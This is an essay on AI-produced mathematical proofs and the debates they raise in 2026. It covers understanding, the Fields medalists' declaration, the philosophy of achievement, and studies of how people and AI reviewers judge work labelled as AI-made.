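Exposition can also be too smooth. Tao says that people writing up a proof usually leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a sudden change of notation. He calls this "natural friction", and it shows readers where to slow down. AI-written proofs often devote pages to trivial steps and cover the new idea only briefly.

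Tao's example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered with annotations that Tao made when he was young and very frustrated. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. Tao is not a typical reader, and others may have given up on Bourgain, so Tao's experience is a weak argument for difficult writing. But it is useful to know where the difficulty lies. An AI system could in principle provide that information too, for instance by reporting which steps took many attempts and which approaches failed. Tao points out that current systems, especially proprietary ones, are opaque about how they solve problems.

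### A counterexample and a method

The Jacobian counterexample is about as easy to check as a major result can be. 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives it in full. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map takes a point (x, y, z) to the point (P, Q, R), where

- P = u³z + u(3u + 1)y²
- Q = y + 3xu²z + 3x(3u + 1)y²
- R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)

The Jacobian determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, so the map doesn't flatten any small region of space. If the conjecture were true, the map would have an inverse, so no two points could land in the same place. But (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all land on (0, 2, 0), as a reader can confirm by hand.

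A reader who has done this arithmetic knows that the conjecture is false but has learned almost nothing else. The formula doesn't show how anyone could have thought of it, whether it belongs to a family of similar maps, or whether two variables would have been enough. This is why Goldberg could say that it teaches mathematicians nothing.

Within two days of the announcement, Tao (2026) had written an AI-assisted explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. It starts from the fact that a nonzero Jacobian guarantees an inverse near each point. If the conjecture were true, these local inverses would always fit together into a single inverse for the whole space. An explanation therefore has to show how they can fail to fit together, and the formula alone does not show this. About two weeks later, Tao (2026) gave only a partial explanation of a counterexample to the HRT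 conjecture in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*. That conjecture concerns copies of a single function shifted in time and frequency.

The unit distance result, by contrast, included from the start a method that other people could learn, partly because the problem required one. A single map can refute the Jacobian conjecture, but Erdős's conjecture is about how the number of unit distances grows as the number of points increases. No single arrangement of points could refute it, so the model needed a method that works for infinitely many sizes of point set.

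Number theory enters the problem in an elementary way. In a square grid with spacing 1, every point well inside has 12 others at distance exactly 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these distances into unit distances, whereas the original grid has only 4 unit distances per point. Erdős obtained his best arrangements by choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in many more ways. The model also used number theory to improve on his arrangements, and this was the part of the proof Alon admired.

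When Bloom asked whether people now understand discrete geometry better, he answered with a "moderated yes". This is fairly strong evidence that an AI-produced proof can advance understanding, and it counts against the common assumption that machines cannot have new ideas. Weatherall and Wolfson, summarizing a 1999 essay by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, write that automated theorem provers are not the kind of thing that can have them. But Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, writes in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026) that the current systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas" and do far more than calculate.

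An original idea can be hard to learn from if the paper is badly written. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) finds "some tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October collection but calls the papers "atrociously written".

### The Fields medalists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration protesting these developments that he had signed with 24 other Fields medalists. They argue that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". In their view, famous problems used to serve as "landmarks and lighthouses" because a solution was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories consider solving problems "only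 a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and they fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They write that ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive" without people willing to develop them.

The signatories do not reject AI, which they say could enhance and accelerate genuine understanding. At least one of them, Tao, had been enthusiastic about it. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before. More than 7,000 people added their names within a week.

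Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who does AI research at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medalists' objections "will not age well" in his reply, published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he thinks that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. They also build on theorems they have never fully understood, so he sees verified machine proofs as an addition to their tools. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and points out that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific problem, which nobody misses now that satellites solve it.

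Nguyen is right that individuals rely on mathematics they don't understand. But people wrote the proof of the classification, and each author understood at least their own part. Although no one person understands the whole proof, it is different from a proof that nobody understands, which is something new.

In the comparison with longitude, the navigator already knows what to ask for, and a satellite receiver provides it. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that mathematics is different, even for people who care only about its uses, because someone who lacks crucial understanding cannot work out what to ask. A scientist who brings a problem to a mathematician may have asked the wrong question, and an answer without an explanation gives her little chance of finding out. Cohn's argument does not make understanding necessary in every case, but it is a good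 reason not to call understanding a luxury.

Gowers agreed with much of the declaration, including that mathematics faces a crisis, but he did not sign it. He objects to the claim that conceptual understanding is the primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. Gowers counts himself among those whose temperament seems to be wrong by the declaration's standard. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along this spectrum.

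His objection makes it harder to call understanding "primary", but it doesn't show that understanding is unimportant. It also shows why the same AI-produced proof can disappoint two mathematicians for different reasons. One who wanted to understand the problem may learn too little from the proof, while one who wanted to solve it has lost the chance to be first, however well the proof is explained.

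### A library of every proof

In Litt's imaginary library, a visitor can read as much as she likes but can never prove anything new, which makes it a good test of the medalists' position. Litt does not think such a library would put mathematicians out of work. "My job wouldn’t even change at all," he says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, because the job is already to try to understand things.

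Rav's 1999 essay describes a bleaker thought experiment, which Weatherall and Wolfson retell, about an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true or false. Rav thought it would doom mathematics, because mathematicians invent their best methods and concepts while looking for proofs. The library gives reasons as well as verdicts, so anyone who agrees with Thurston should much prefer it to the oracle. Rav might still have worried about the library, since nobody there needs to search for a proof. Litt has to assume that people can develop new concepts by reading and asking questions. People already do some of this, as any student does, but it is unclear how much they would do if they never had to prove anything themselves.

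Most of the books would also be worthless. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) observes that a monkey could apply the rules of logic to the axioms forever without considering what the resulting theorems mean. The library contains everything the monkey would ever produce, so a visitor would need the guides just to find the few books worth reading.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI might "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Calegari says AI could not solve his own field, number theory, even if it settled every open problem in the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures at the center of the field. He says calling number theory solved at that point would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry.

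### An AI that teaches

Bessis expects that without guides, formal mathematics will split into two layers: Mathlib, which people can understand, and "Mathslop", his name for results that are known to be true through proofs no person has ever understood. A reader who discussed *The fall of the theorem economy* on the forum LessWrong replied that this would not last, because superhuman AIs could easily explain such results, up to the limits of what people can take in. In the second response that Proofs and Prompts published, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, similarly asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but not at explaining them.

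Weatherall and Wolfson consider an AI that develops a body of new theorems, then writes textbooks, makes video lectures and answers students' questions. They agree that it would be helpful, as a good teacher is, but argue that the text is "essentially sterile" and that the real contribution is whatever a mathematician thinks of while engaging with it. They also believe that such a machine would prove its theorems for the wrong reasons, because its work would not come from an ever deeper understanding of earlier ideas.

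The first of these objections applies equally to people, since a book by Thurston is also sterile until someone reads it. Weatherall and Wolfson nearly say this when they compare an AI's proof with one by a lone genius who never shares it. They think neither has value unless it stimulates other mathematicians.

The second objection does concern machines, but it has little to do with what a reader learns. Suppose a person and an AI wrote the same textbook, word for word. A student would understand the theorems equally well from either copy, and could explain them, vary their assumptions and apply their ideas to new problems. The machine's reasons might matter indirectly, if a system that had learned from old papers kept working on questions that no longer interested anyone. Readers could notice this and object to the questions without knowing who had chosen them.

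Litt accepts that a machine might one day understand its results, explain them beautifully and choose questions that people care about. He still thinks human mathematicians would have work to do, because people would come to understand the machine's explanations only by studying them, discussing them and teaching them to one another. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a future in which this learning breaks down and mathematical progress stalls even though AI is superhuman. Litt offers it as a warning rather than a prediction.

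The complaint that AI proofs leave people without understanding is reasonable only when nobody explains the proof or nobody studies the explanation. A mathematician who fully understands an excellent explanation and still wishes a person had found the proof must object for some other reason.

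## Why people care how a result was reached

A mathematician can value the act of proving a theorem as well as the proof itself. Philosophers distinguished the two long before 2026, mostly when writing about mountains, paintings and games.

### What counts as an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product doesn't have to be valuable. Standing on top of Mount Everest does nobody much good, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay achieved something great by being the first to climb it. A passenger who reaches the summit by helicopter gets the same product but achieves hardly anything, because the trip is easy for her. The pilot does achieve something, because landing there is so hard that nobody managed it until 2005.

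Difficulty alone doesn't make something an achievement. John Danaher's blog post *the intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) gives the example of winning a lottery, which is extremely hard to bring about. The winner helped cause the win by buying a ticket, but she got lucky. Gwen Bradford still counts the discovery of penicillin as an achievement, although it involved plenty of luck, because it also took competence. According to von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016), her book explains competence roughly as having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the product. On this account, beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more.

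This explains why typing a famous conjecture into an AI system and receiving a proof is usually no great achievement. The user makes little effort and may know almost nothing about how the system reached the proof.

Bradford thinks achievements are good for people because they exercise two characteristic human capacities, the will and reason. A valuable product, such as a cure for cancer, makes the achievement even more valuable.

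Her account measures difficulty by how much effort the person makes. Von Kriegstein objects that, on this view, Michael Phelps's Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for him than swimming a mile within an hour was for a third-grader. Likewise, a modest theorem that exhausts a doctoral student for a year would be a greater achievement than a deep one that comes easily to Terence Tao. Mathematicians would not normally say this, because when they call a theorem difficult, they usually mean that it is hard for mathematicians in general.

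### What is wrong with a forgery

In the late 1930s a Dutch museum acquired *The Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer. After the war, Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that the painting was just as beautiful after the confession, since its colors and shapes had not changed, but that it lacked originality. Vermeer had developed a new way of painting in the 17th century, and imitating it in the 20th was a much smaller accomplishment.

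Denis Dutton argued in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that every work of art is also a performance, so nobody can judge it properly without knowing what the artist did. His example was a listener who admires a pianist's speed on a recording and then learns that an engineer sped it up. The recording sounds the same, but the listener now knows that the pianist didn't play that fast.

Lessing's view fits a proof when it is used as a reason to believe a theorem, since the argument works equally well whoever wrote it. Dutton's view fits much of the praise mathematicians give one another. A text can be elegant by itself, but "clever", one of Noga Alon's words for the unit distance proof, seems to describe whoever or whatever thought of it.

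A forgery also deceives people, but an AI-produced result does not if its authors label it openly. A mathematician who hid the AI's part would resemble Dutton's pianist, because her theorem would be as good as it appeared but she would have overstated her own performance.

### One theorem, proved by a person and by a machine

In 2026 Ronnie Cheng and an AI system called Danus proved versions of the same theorem about matroids. A matroid is a finite set with a rule for which of its subsets count as independent, modeled on independence among vectors. Matroids that come from vectors have certain smooth geometric spaces associated with them, and each of these spaces has a tangent bundle, which records the directions in which one can move from each point. Other matroids have no such spaces, so they have no tangent bundle. Cheng's *Tangent classes for matroid building sets* (2026) constructs an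 algebraic substitute, called a tangent class, that exists for both kinds of matroid.

Cheng described the result over lunch in May to Shurui Liu, a mathematician at Stanford who helped to develop Danus. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) recalls that Cheng agreed to delay posting his paper so that the team could try the problem on its systems. Danus worked on it from 14 to 18 June, and Cheng and Liu (2026) published the proof in July in *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications*. Seven AI agents searched in parallel for about 50 hours of running time. An AI verifier accepted 3,157 intermediate statements, and the proof of the final theorem depends on 664 of them.

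Both proofs show that the tangent class has three properties. It agrees with the real tangent bundle when there is one, it gives the correct dimensions for a ring attached to the matroid, and certain numbers computed from it are at least as large as they are for ordinary projective space. Both proofs also use Cheng's earlier work. The team withheld his new paper from Danus, but one step of the Danus proof relies on a paper he posted in 2025.

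The main differences are these:

| | Cheng | Danus |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Shiyue Li asked whether Cheng's earlier construction could be extended | The prompt asked for a class with the three properties |
| The strategy | Matt Larson suggested working from the largest case | No person suggested a route |
| The construction | Uses a formula for how a tangent bundle changes when one modifies a space in a standard way | Adapts a class that four other mathematicians had defined for the largest case |
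| Further results | A duality statement and another inequality | None requested |

Danus also needed a correction. It first solved an easier version of the problem that allowed fractions instead of whole numbers, partly because the prompt was ambiguous. It solved the full version after people pointed this out. Its proof of one lemma is still incomplete, and Cheng and Liu refer readers to Cheng's own paper for a short argument that works.

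Danus's proof and Cheng's reach the same main conclusion by different constructions, so Weinreich (2026) is only loosely right that Danus wrote "an equivalent proof to Cheng's". The quotation comes from *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, an essay that calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics. A reader could prefer either proof without caring where it came from.

Mathematicians can easily mistake a dislike of a particular proof for a dislike of its origin. In *Beauty Is a Trap?*, the physicist Chad Orzel describes a lecture in which Nikhil Srivastava compared an AI proof of one of his research problems with the proof he and his students had found. The human proof made one big jump, after which everything seemed inevitable. The AI proof was correct, but Srivastava was "repulsed" by its steps because he saw no reason behind them. He could have reacted the same way to a colleague's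 proof. The comparison can also favor the AI proof. *Danus* (2026), the report on the AI system of that name, describes another conjecture that the system and a human expert proved separately, and says that the expert had not anticipated the system's approach.

Suppose Danus had produced a paper identical to Cheng's, so that only the origin differed. Cheng would have used his own skill to overcome the difficulties, while the people running Danus gave it the problem and instructions such as "Please summarize the current status". By Bradford's definition, the proof would be an achievement for Cheng but not much of one for them. Building Danus could well be an achievement, as flying the helicopter is.

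The Danus proof interested some people mainly because a machine had found it. The theorem was no longer new, since Cheng's paper had come out with a proof about two weeks earlier.

### The novice between two grandmasters

Weinreich compares people who pass on AI-produced mathematics to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other board. The grandmasters are playing each other, so she will either win one game and lose the other or draw both. If she wins, her moves were as good as a grandmaster's, because a grandmaster chose them, but nobody would conclude that she plays well.

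The example separates the quality of a game from the quality of the player, just as the two copies of Cheng's paper separate a proof from the work of proving it. It applies well to someone who posts an AI-written proof she cannot follow, but less well to Cheng and Liu. They noticed that Danus had answered the wrong version of the question, and the novice could not have noticed anything like that.

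Weinreich is also referring to Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, because Tao disclosed that he had obtained much of it from AI. But Tao can judge an explanation, correct it and answer questions about it. Someone who does this is doing more than passing on ideas, even if the best ones came from elsewhere.

### The case for ignoring the path

The opposing view is that a theorem is worth the same however anyone found it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, defend this after using ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to find proofs for five problems about Banach spaces, which are spaces, often infinite-dimensional, with a notion of length. Their argument has roughly this form:

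1. The lasting value of a theorem depends on its mathematical content: how strong the statement is, how deep and clear the ideas are, how well someone has explained them, and what new work they make possible.
2. Once someone has stated, proved and properly checked a theorem, its content does not depend on whether the path to it involved a pencil, a colleague or an AI system.
3. So the path makes no difference to the theorem's mathematical value.
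4. Mathematicians should judge results by their mathematical value.
5. So they should not mark a result down because AI found it.

The second premise is hard to deny. Before anyone has checked a proof, its origin can be evidence about whether it is right, but the premise concerns theorems that people have already checked. Someone could dispute the first premise by treating the performance as part of the work, as Dutton does. That is less plausible for a theorem than for a piano recording, because people use theorems to prove other things, and the performance makes no difference to that use.

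The fourth step is ambiguous, because "judging a result" can mean deciding how good the theorem is or how well its author did. The argument shows that AI's involvement should not affect the first judgment, but gives no reason to ignore it in the second. Acuaviva and Acuaviva partly accept this, agreeing that there is "something personally and culturally meaningful" about a particular mathematician discovering a theorem through her own insight. They still want the profession to evaluate results regardless of origin, partly because they worry that people will otherwise hide their use of AI. This argument about incentives could be right even if a result's origin does matter to how well its author did.

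A theorem and the act of proving it seem to have separate values, because either value can exist without the other. A teenager who works out a proof of a 200-year-old theorem, unaware that it has already been proved, has achieved something, although mathematics has gained nothing new. An AI system can give mathematics a new theorem even if no person achieves much in the process.

Weinreich goes further and claims that mathematicians care more about solving problems than about the solutions. His evidence includes that they are invited to speak about whatever they proved last, regardless of its importance. But the latest result is also the one the audience is least likely to know. Mathematicians also check whether a problem is still open before they spend a year on it. They would have no reason to do this if only the solving mattered, so they must also care about adding something new.

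### Whether it is only about status

A less flattering explanation is that mathematicians defend the process because difficult proofs brought them status. Some evidence for this comes from Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July. He says in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that when mathematicians are absorbed in a problem, "you just want to win", and he gave up enjoyable side projects to pursue the medal.

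But the same profile describes him at 12, after he did badly in the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad. He found a blackboard at a nearby university and worked for hours on a geometry problem he had missed. Solving it could no longer improve his score, but he was "super happy" when he succeeded. Similarly, Bradford notes that people bake bread and brew beer at home even when they could easily get something better, and most of them aren't likely to become famous for it.

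An achievement's value may still depend partly on comparison with other people. Ian Dunkle's *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) measures difficulty by how hard others would have to work to compete, rather than how hard the person worked. This gives a better answer about Phelps and the third-grader. It also makes achievement comparative without reducing it to status, since a runner can beat every rival's time even if nobody finds out.

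If AI systems count as competitors, though, a human proof loses much of its value as soon as a machine could easily match it. Chess suggests that people need not treat them as competitors. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, and people still admire a world champion, much as they admire a sprinter who is slower than a car. Mathematicians could also compare themselves only with other people, but they would have to know what help each person had used.

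Concern about status probably explains part of why people react so strongly to AI, and people may also overvalue a process just because it looks laborious. Neither would explain why someone works hard on a problem that nobody else will ever hear about.

### Choosing a problem and steering a system

Help does not automatically cancel an achievement. Hillary and Tenzing's ascent of Everest was an achievement even though they used bottled oxygen and had the support of a large expedition. Whether success with help is an achievement depends on how much difficulty was left for the people involved and how far their own competence explains their success. For work done with AI, the answer therefore depends on how the AI was used.

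Choosing a good problem can be an achievement, but it is different from proving the result. Kevin Beanland proposed two of the five problems in the Acuavivas' paper, and both came out of his many years of research. Copying a well-known conjecture from a list takes much less effort. OpenAI used the same prompt for almost all of its October collection, so whoever submitted a particular problem contributed very little to its solution.

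Steering an AI system can mean many things. *Relaxed coparking functions and Stanley's conjecture for matroid h-vectors* (2026) lists what its author and the AI systems each contributed. He had the idea of relaxing a set of conditions at troublesome points, and Claude turned it into precise definitions. He suggested how one of the resulting sets should behave, and Claude worked out the reduction and found a characterization that replaced his own earlier argument. ChatGPT found a case in which the mathematical model fails. The author didn't do all the mathematics, but his ideas shaped the theorem, and someone without them could not have obtained the same paper just by using the same AI systems.

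Sometimes the human contribution comes afterwards. Liu describes how Rethlas, an earlier system that Danus builds on, tested a conjecture that certain polynomials attached to matroids have only real roots. It found a counterexample in just under five hours. The human authors then turned the example into a general method and used it to show that the coefficients of these polynomials can fall and then rise again, which refuted a second conjecture. The system had neither generalized its construction nor noticed the connection to the second conjecture, so the method was the human authors' achievement, even though the counterexample was not.

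Short hints are the hardest cases for Bradford's account. *Danus* reports that when a problem needed an idea that none of the models proposed, adding more agents only made the system repeat itself, until a person supplied the idea. An expert might think of such a hint in a minute. If effort is what counts, that minute is worth less than a week of dull supervision, which seems wrong. Counting the years it took to become an expert would make almost anything an expert does an achievement. It is more natural to say that the hint was a large contribution because the proof depended on it and few people could have thought of it.

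Liu ranks the people involved in an AI-assisted proof by how much they contribute to human understanding. He puts those who explain the solution first, those who solve the problem with the tools second, and those who build the tools far behind, even though he builds such tools himself. Understanding is a separate good from achievement, however, so a toolmaker could still have the greatest achievement of the three.

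### When nothing is left to find out

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that automating the skilled parts of a job can remove that achievement even if the product is as good as before. They call this an achievement gap, the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person deserves the blame. A theorem that an AI system proves from a single prompt leaves an achievement gap, since people gain a result but may have nobody to admire for it.

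People could still look for achievement outside work, and Bernard Suits imagined a world in which they could find it nowhere else. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In golf, the aim is to get a ball into a hole, and the rules forbid carrying it there, which would be the easiest way. Players accept the rules because without them there would be no game. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, thinks scholars too often quote Suits's definition without the rest of the book. In Suits's utopia, machines supply everything that anyone could want, including the answer to every scientific question. He concludes that people there would have nothing to do but play games.

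As long as nobody had an easier way to find proofs, the obstacles in mathematics were necessary, so it was not a game in this sense. Climbing Everest was similar until 2005, when a helicopter landed on the summit. The climb itself did not change, but climbers could then be said to be giving up an easier way to the top.

Whether mathematics would become a game in Suits's utopia depends on what the mathematician wants. If she only wants to know whether a conjecture is true, refusing to ask the machine creates an unnecessary obstacle, so she is playing a game. If she wants to understand why it is true, working on it herself may be the best way to learn, even with the answer available. If so, the obstacle is necessary and she is not playing. If she wants to be the one who proves it, the machine can't give her what she wants. Suits could reply that this last aim includes a rule, that she must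 find the proof herself, just as the aim of winning at golf includes the rules of golf.

Suits presented his utopia of games as an ideal of existence, but he doubted that everyone could bear it. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people deciding that a life spent on games is not worth living. They persuade themselves that scientific problems the computers solved long ago need solving again, and eventually they ban the computers. They mistakenly think the world still needs their answers. A mathematician can prove a known theorem again because she enjoys the difficulty or wants to see why it is true, without believing that the world needs her proof.

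## Whether people mark down work labelled as AI-made

A mathematician may have good reasons to admire a theorem less when a machine proved it. People might also think less of AI-produced work for bad reasons, or doubt it more than the evidence warrants. The disclosure penalty is the loss of trust or esteem that follows from saying AI was used.

Comparing the ratings of AI-made and human work can't measure the penalty for AI involvement, because the two may also differ in quality. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) summarize an analysis of real peer review, which found that human reviewers give weak papers lower ratings when the papers contain detectable AI text. The reviewers may have disliked the AI's involvement, or those papers may have been worse.

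To test whether a label changes how people judge a work, researchers can show everyone the same work and randomly vary the label. In one experiment, all the paintings came from an AI system, but the researchers randomly labelled each one "human-created" or "AI-created". People rated paintings with the human label higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. The paintings were the same under both labels, so the labels must have caused the difference.

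### Effort as a sign of quality

Psychologists used this design long before AI image generators existed. In 2004 Justin Kruger and three colleagues proposed the effort heuristic, a rule of thumb in which people judge something's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. They gave everyone the same poem, but told some readers that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more and thought a magazine should pay more for it. In a second experiment, people tended to prefer whichever of two paintings they believed had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on effort about as much as novices did. In a third, which used pictures of medieval armor, the effect was stronger when the picture was blurry.

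A 2023 replication listed in FORRT's *The effort heuristic* confirmed the result for paintings but not for the poem, and a second attempt with the poem gave mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that participants inferred quality from effort if they had been led to think that good art takes effort, but not if they had been led to think that it takes talent.

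A theorem that an AI system proves from one prompt looks almost effortless, so people who judge work by the effort behind it would value it less. Mathematicians may be less prone to this than people judging poems, since they often praise a short proof that avoids a long calculation. The result with blurry images of armor suggests that mathematicians would be most prone to it when they cannot inspect the proof properly.

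### Trust in people who admit using AI

The largest set of experiments on disclosure measured trust in the person who used AI, not only views of the work. Schilke and Reimann (2025) reported 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma*, with more than 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People consistently trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when he disclosed using AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by about 20%.

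Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by perceived legitimacy, meaning how far people think someone is doing the work in a proper and accepted way. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. People trusted AI users even less when someone else exposed them than when they disclosed their use themselves.

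These results are good evidence of a penalty in ordinary work, but they don't show how large it would be among mathematicians in late 2026. The experiments came before AI had solved any famous open problem, and the University of Arizona notes that the penalty may fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable.

People can think less of an author for using AI without thinking less of the work. In Rae's study of written content, people trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its creator had used AI, but they thought creators who had used it were less qualified and less hardworking. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and also reports an experiment in which people rated identical texts far more highly when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". So the label sometimes affects how people judge the text as well.

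News is a useful comparison because a headline can be plainly true or false. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments on AI-written news from 2022, in which people believed news less when they thought AI had written it. This was the case for true headlines as well as false ones, so the label did not help people pick out the errors. Leysen and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi showing that the label "AI-generated" reduces belief mainly when readers take it to mean that AI did everything.

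### Researchers judging research

Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning or a related technical field to judge abstracts of research papers that predate ChatGPT. For each paper, the readers saw the original abstract, a version that an AI model had edited, and one that the model had written from the full paper. The researchers told half the readers, chosen at random, which version was which. The other half had to guess, and did so unreliably.

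The edited abstracts received the best ratings and the fully AI-written ones the worst, which could reflect differences in their quality. Comparing the two groups of readers is more informative, because both groups rated the same texts. Leysen and colleagues point out that readers who knew the sources rated all three versions higher than readers who had to guess.

This apparent benefit of disclosure comes from a comparison with readers who had to guess. Guessing made them suspicious of every abstract, including the human ones, unlike ordinary readers who have no reason to think about AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) interprets the result as showing that disclosure removes such suspicions. The experiment therefore suggests that disclosing AI use is better than leaving readers wondering, but it does not show how they would react to a disclosure they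 had not expected. It also used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was far behind the best systems of 2026.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers acting as authors edited abstracts written by either a person or an AI, and only some of them were told which. Those who were told made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts than those who weren't, possibly because people are more reluctant to rewrite a colleague's words. Both groups treated the AI-written abstracts about the same. Expert reviewers then judged the edited abstracts, and their decisions to accept did not depend on whether AI had written the text.

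Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating of a scientific paper. They tested this with AI reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and replaced only the paragraph on how AI was used. Each replacement said either that no AI was used, that AI helped with writing, code or research, that an AI agent planned and ran the experiments, or that AI did everything. Six AI systems produced 23,652 reviews.

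No system gave significantly different ratings to papers that disclosed AI help with writing, code or research. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done everything, and three significantly marked down work by an AI agent. Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. Where the penalty was significant, disclosing an agent's work led to more of the accepted papers being rejected than a second review of the unchanged papers would have, by 8 to 18 percentage points. This difference reached 77 points with one hypothetical, much finer rating scale, because tiny differences in ratings could then change a paper's rank.

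People may react differently from AI reviewers, but the AI reviewers' penalty for work labelled as AI-made shows that such a penalty can arise without envy or fear for one's job. The models may have picked up the pattern from human writing, or inferred that papers by AI agents tend to be worse.

### Where people prefer an algorithm

People sometimes give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. In the experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019), people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and all received the same number as advice. On average they moved 45% of the way toward it if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Professional forecasters in national security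 relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

Seeing a machine fail can reverse the preference. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people became less willing to use a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a person. Participants seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes.

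An estimate of someone's weight is useful only if it is accurate, and nobody expects to admire whoever gives it. A theorem is partly like this. A physicist who needs to know whether an equation has a solution might reasonably prefer an answer labelled as AI-made, while a committee awarding a prize for that answer might reasonably prefer a person's.

### Research ideas judged blind

Reviewers who don't know whether a person or an AI produced a piece of work can judge it without being influenced by the label. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford used this approach in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Some wrote research proposals, and others reviewed these alongside proposals by an AI system. The team rewrote all the proposals in a similar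 style so that the prose would not reveal which were the AI's. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ones.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, from either an AI or a human, and writing a short paper about it. Reviewers judged the finished papers blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further between proposal and paper than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on several measures.

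The follow-up also affects how to interpret the disclosure penalty. Someone who marked down the AI's proposals in 2024 because an AI wrote them would have looked prejudiced, judging by the first set of reviews, but might have been right about how the projects would turn out. Both studies tested a system built on a 2024 model, so they are now useful mainly for their method. Later comparisons in mathematics have the advantage that a referee can judge a finished proof.

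### First Proof

Terence Tao has complained that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions, since companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. He singles out First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, as an exception. For its second batch, mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but not published (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The organizers themselves ran four AI systems on these problems, with no human help during the runs, and obtained 39 solutions.

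Thirty experts met at Harvard in June to referee the solutions. At least two experts judged each solution, and an editorial board used their reports to classify it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two classes, which counted as a pass. Two more received a solution that might have worked after major revisions. No system made real progress on the tenth problem, which was in metric geometry.

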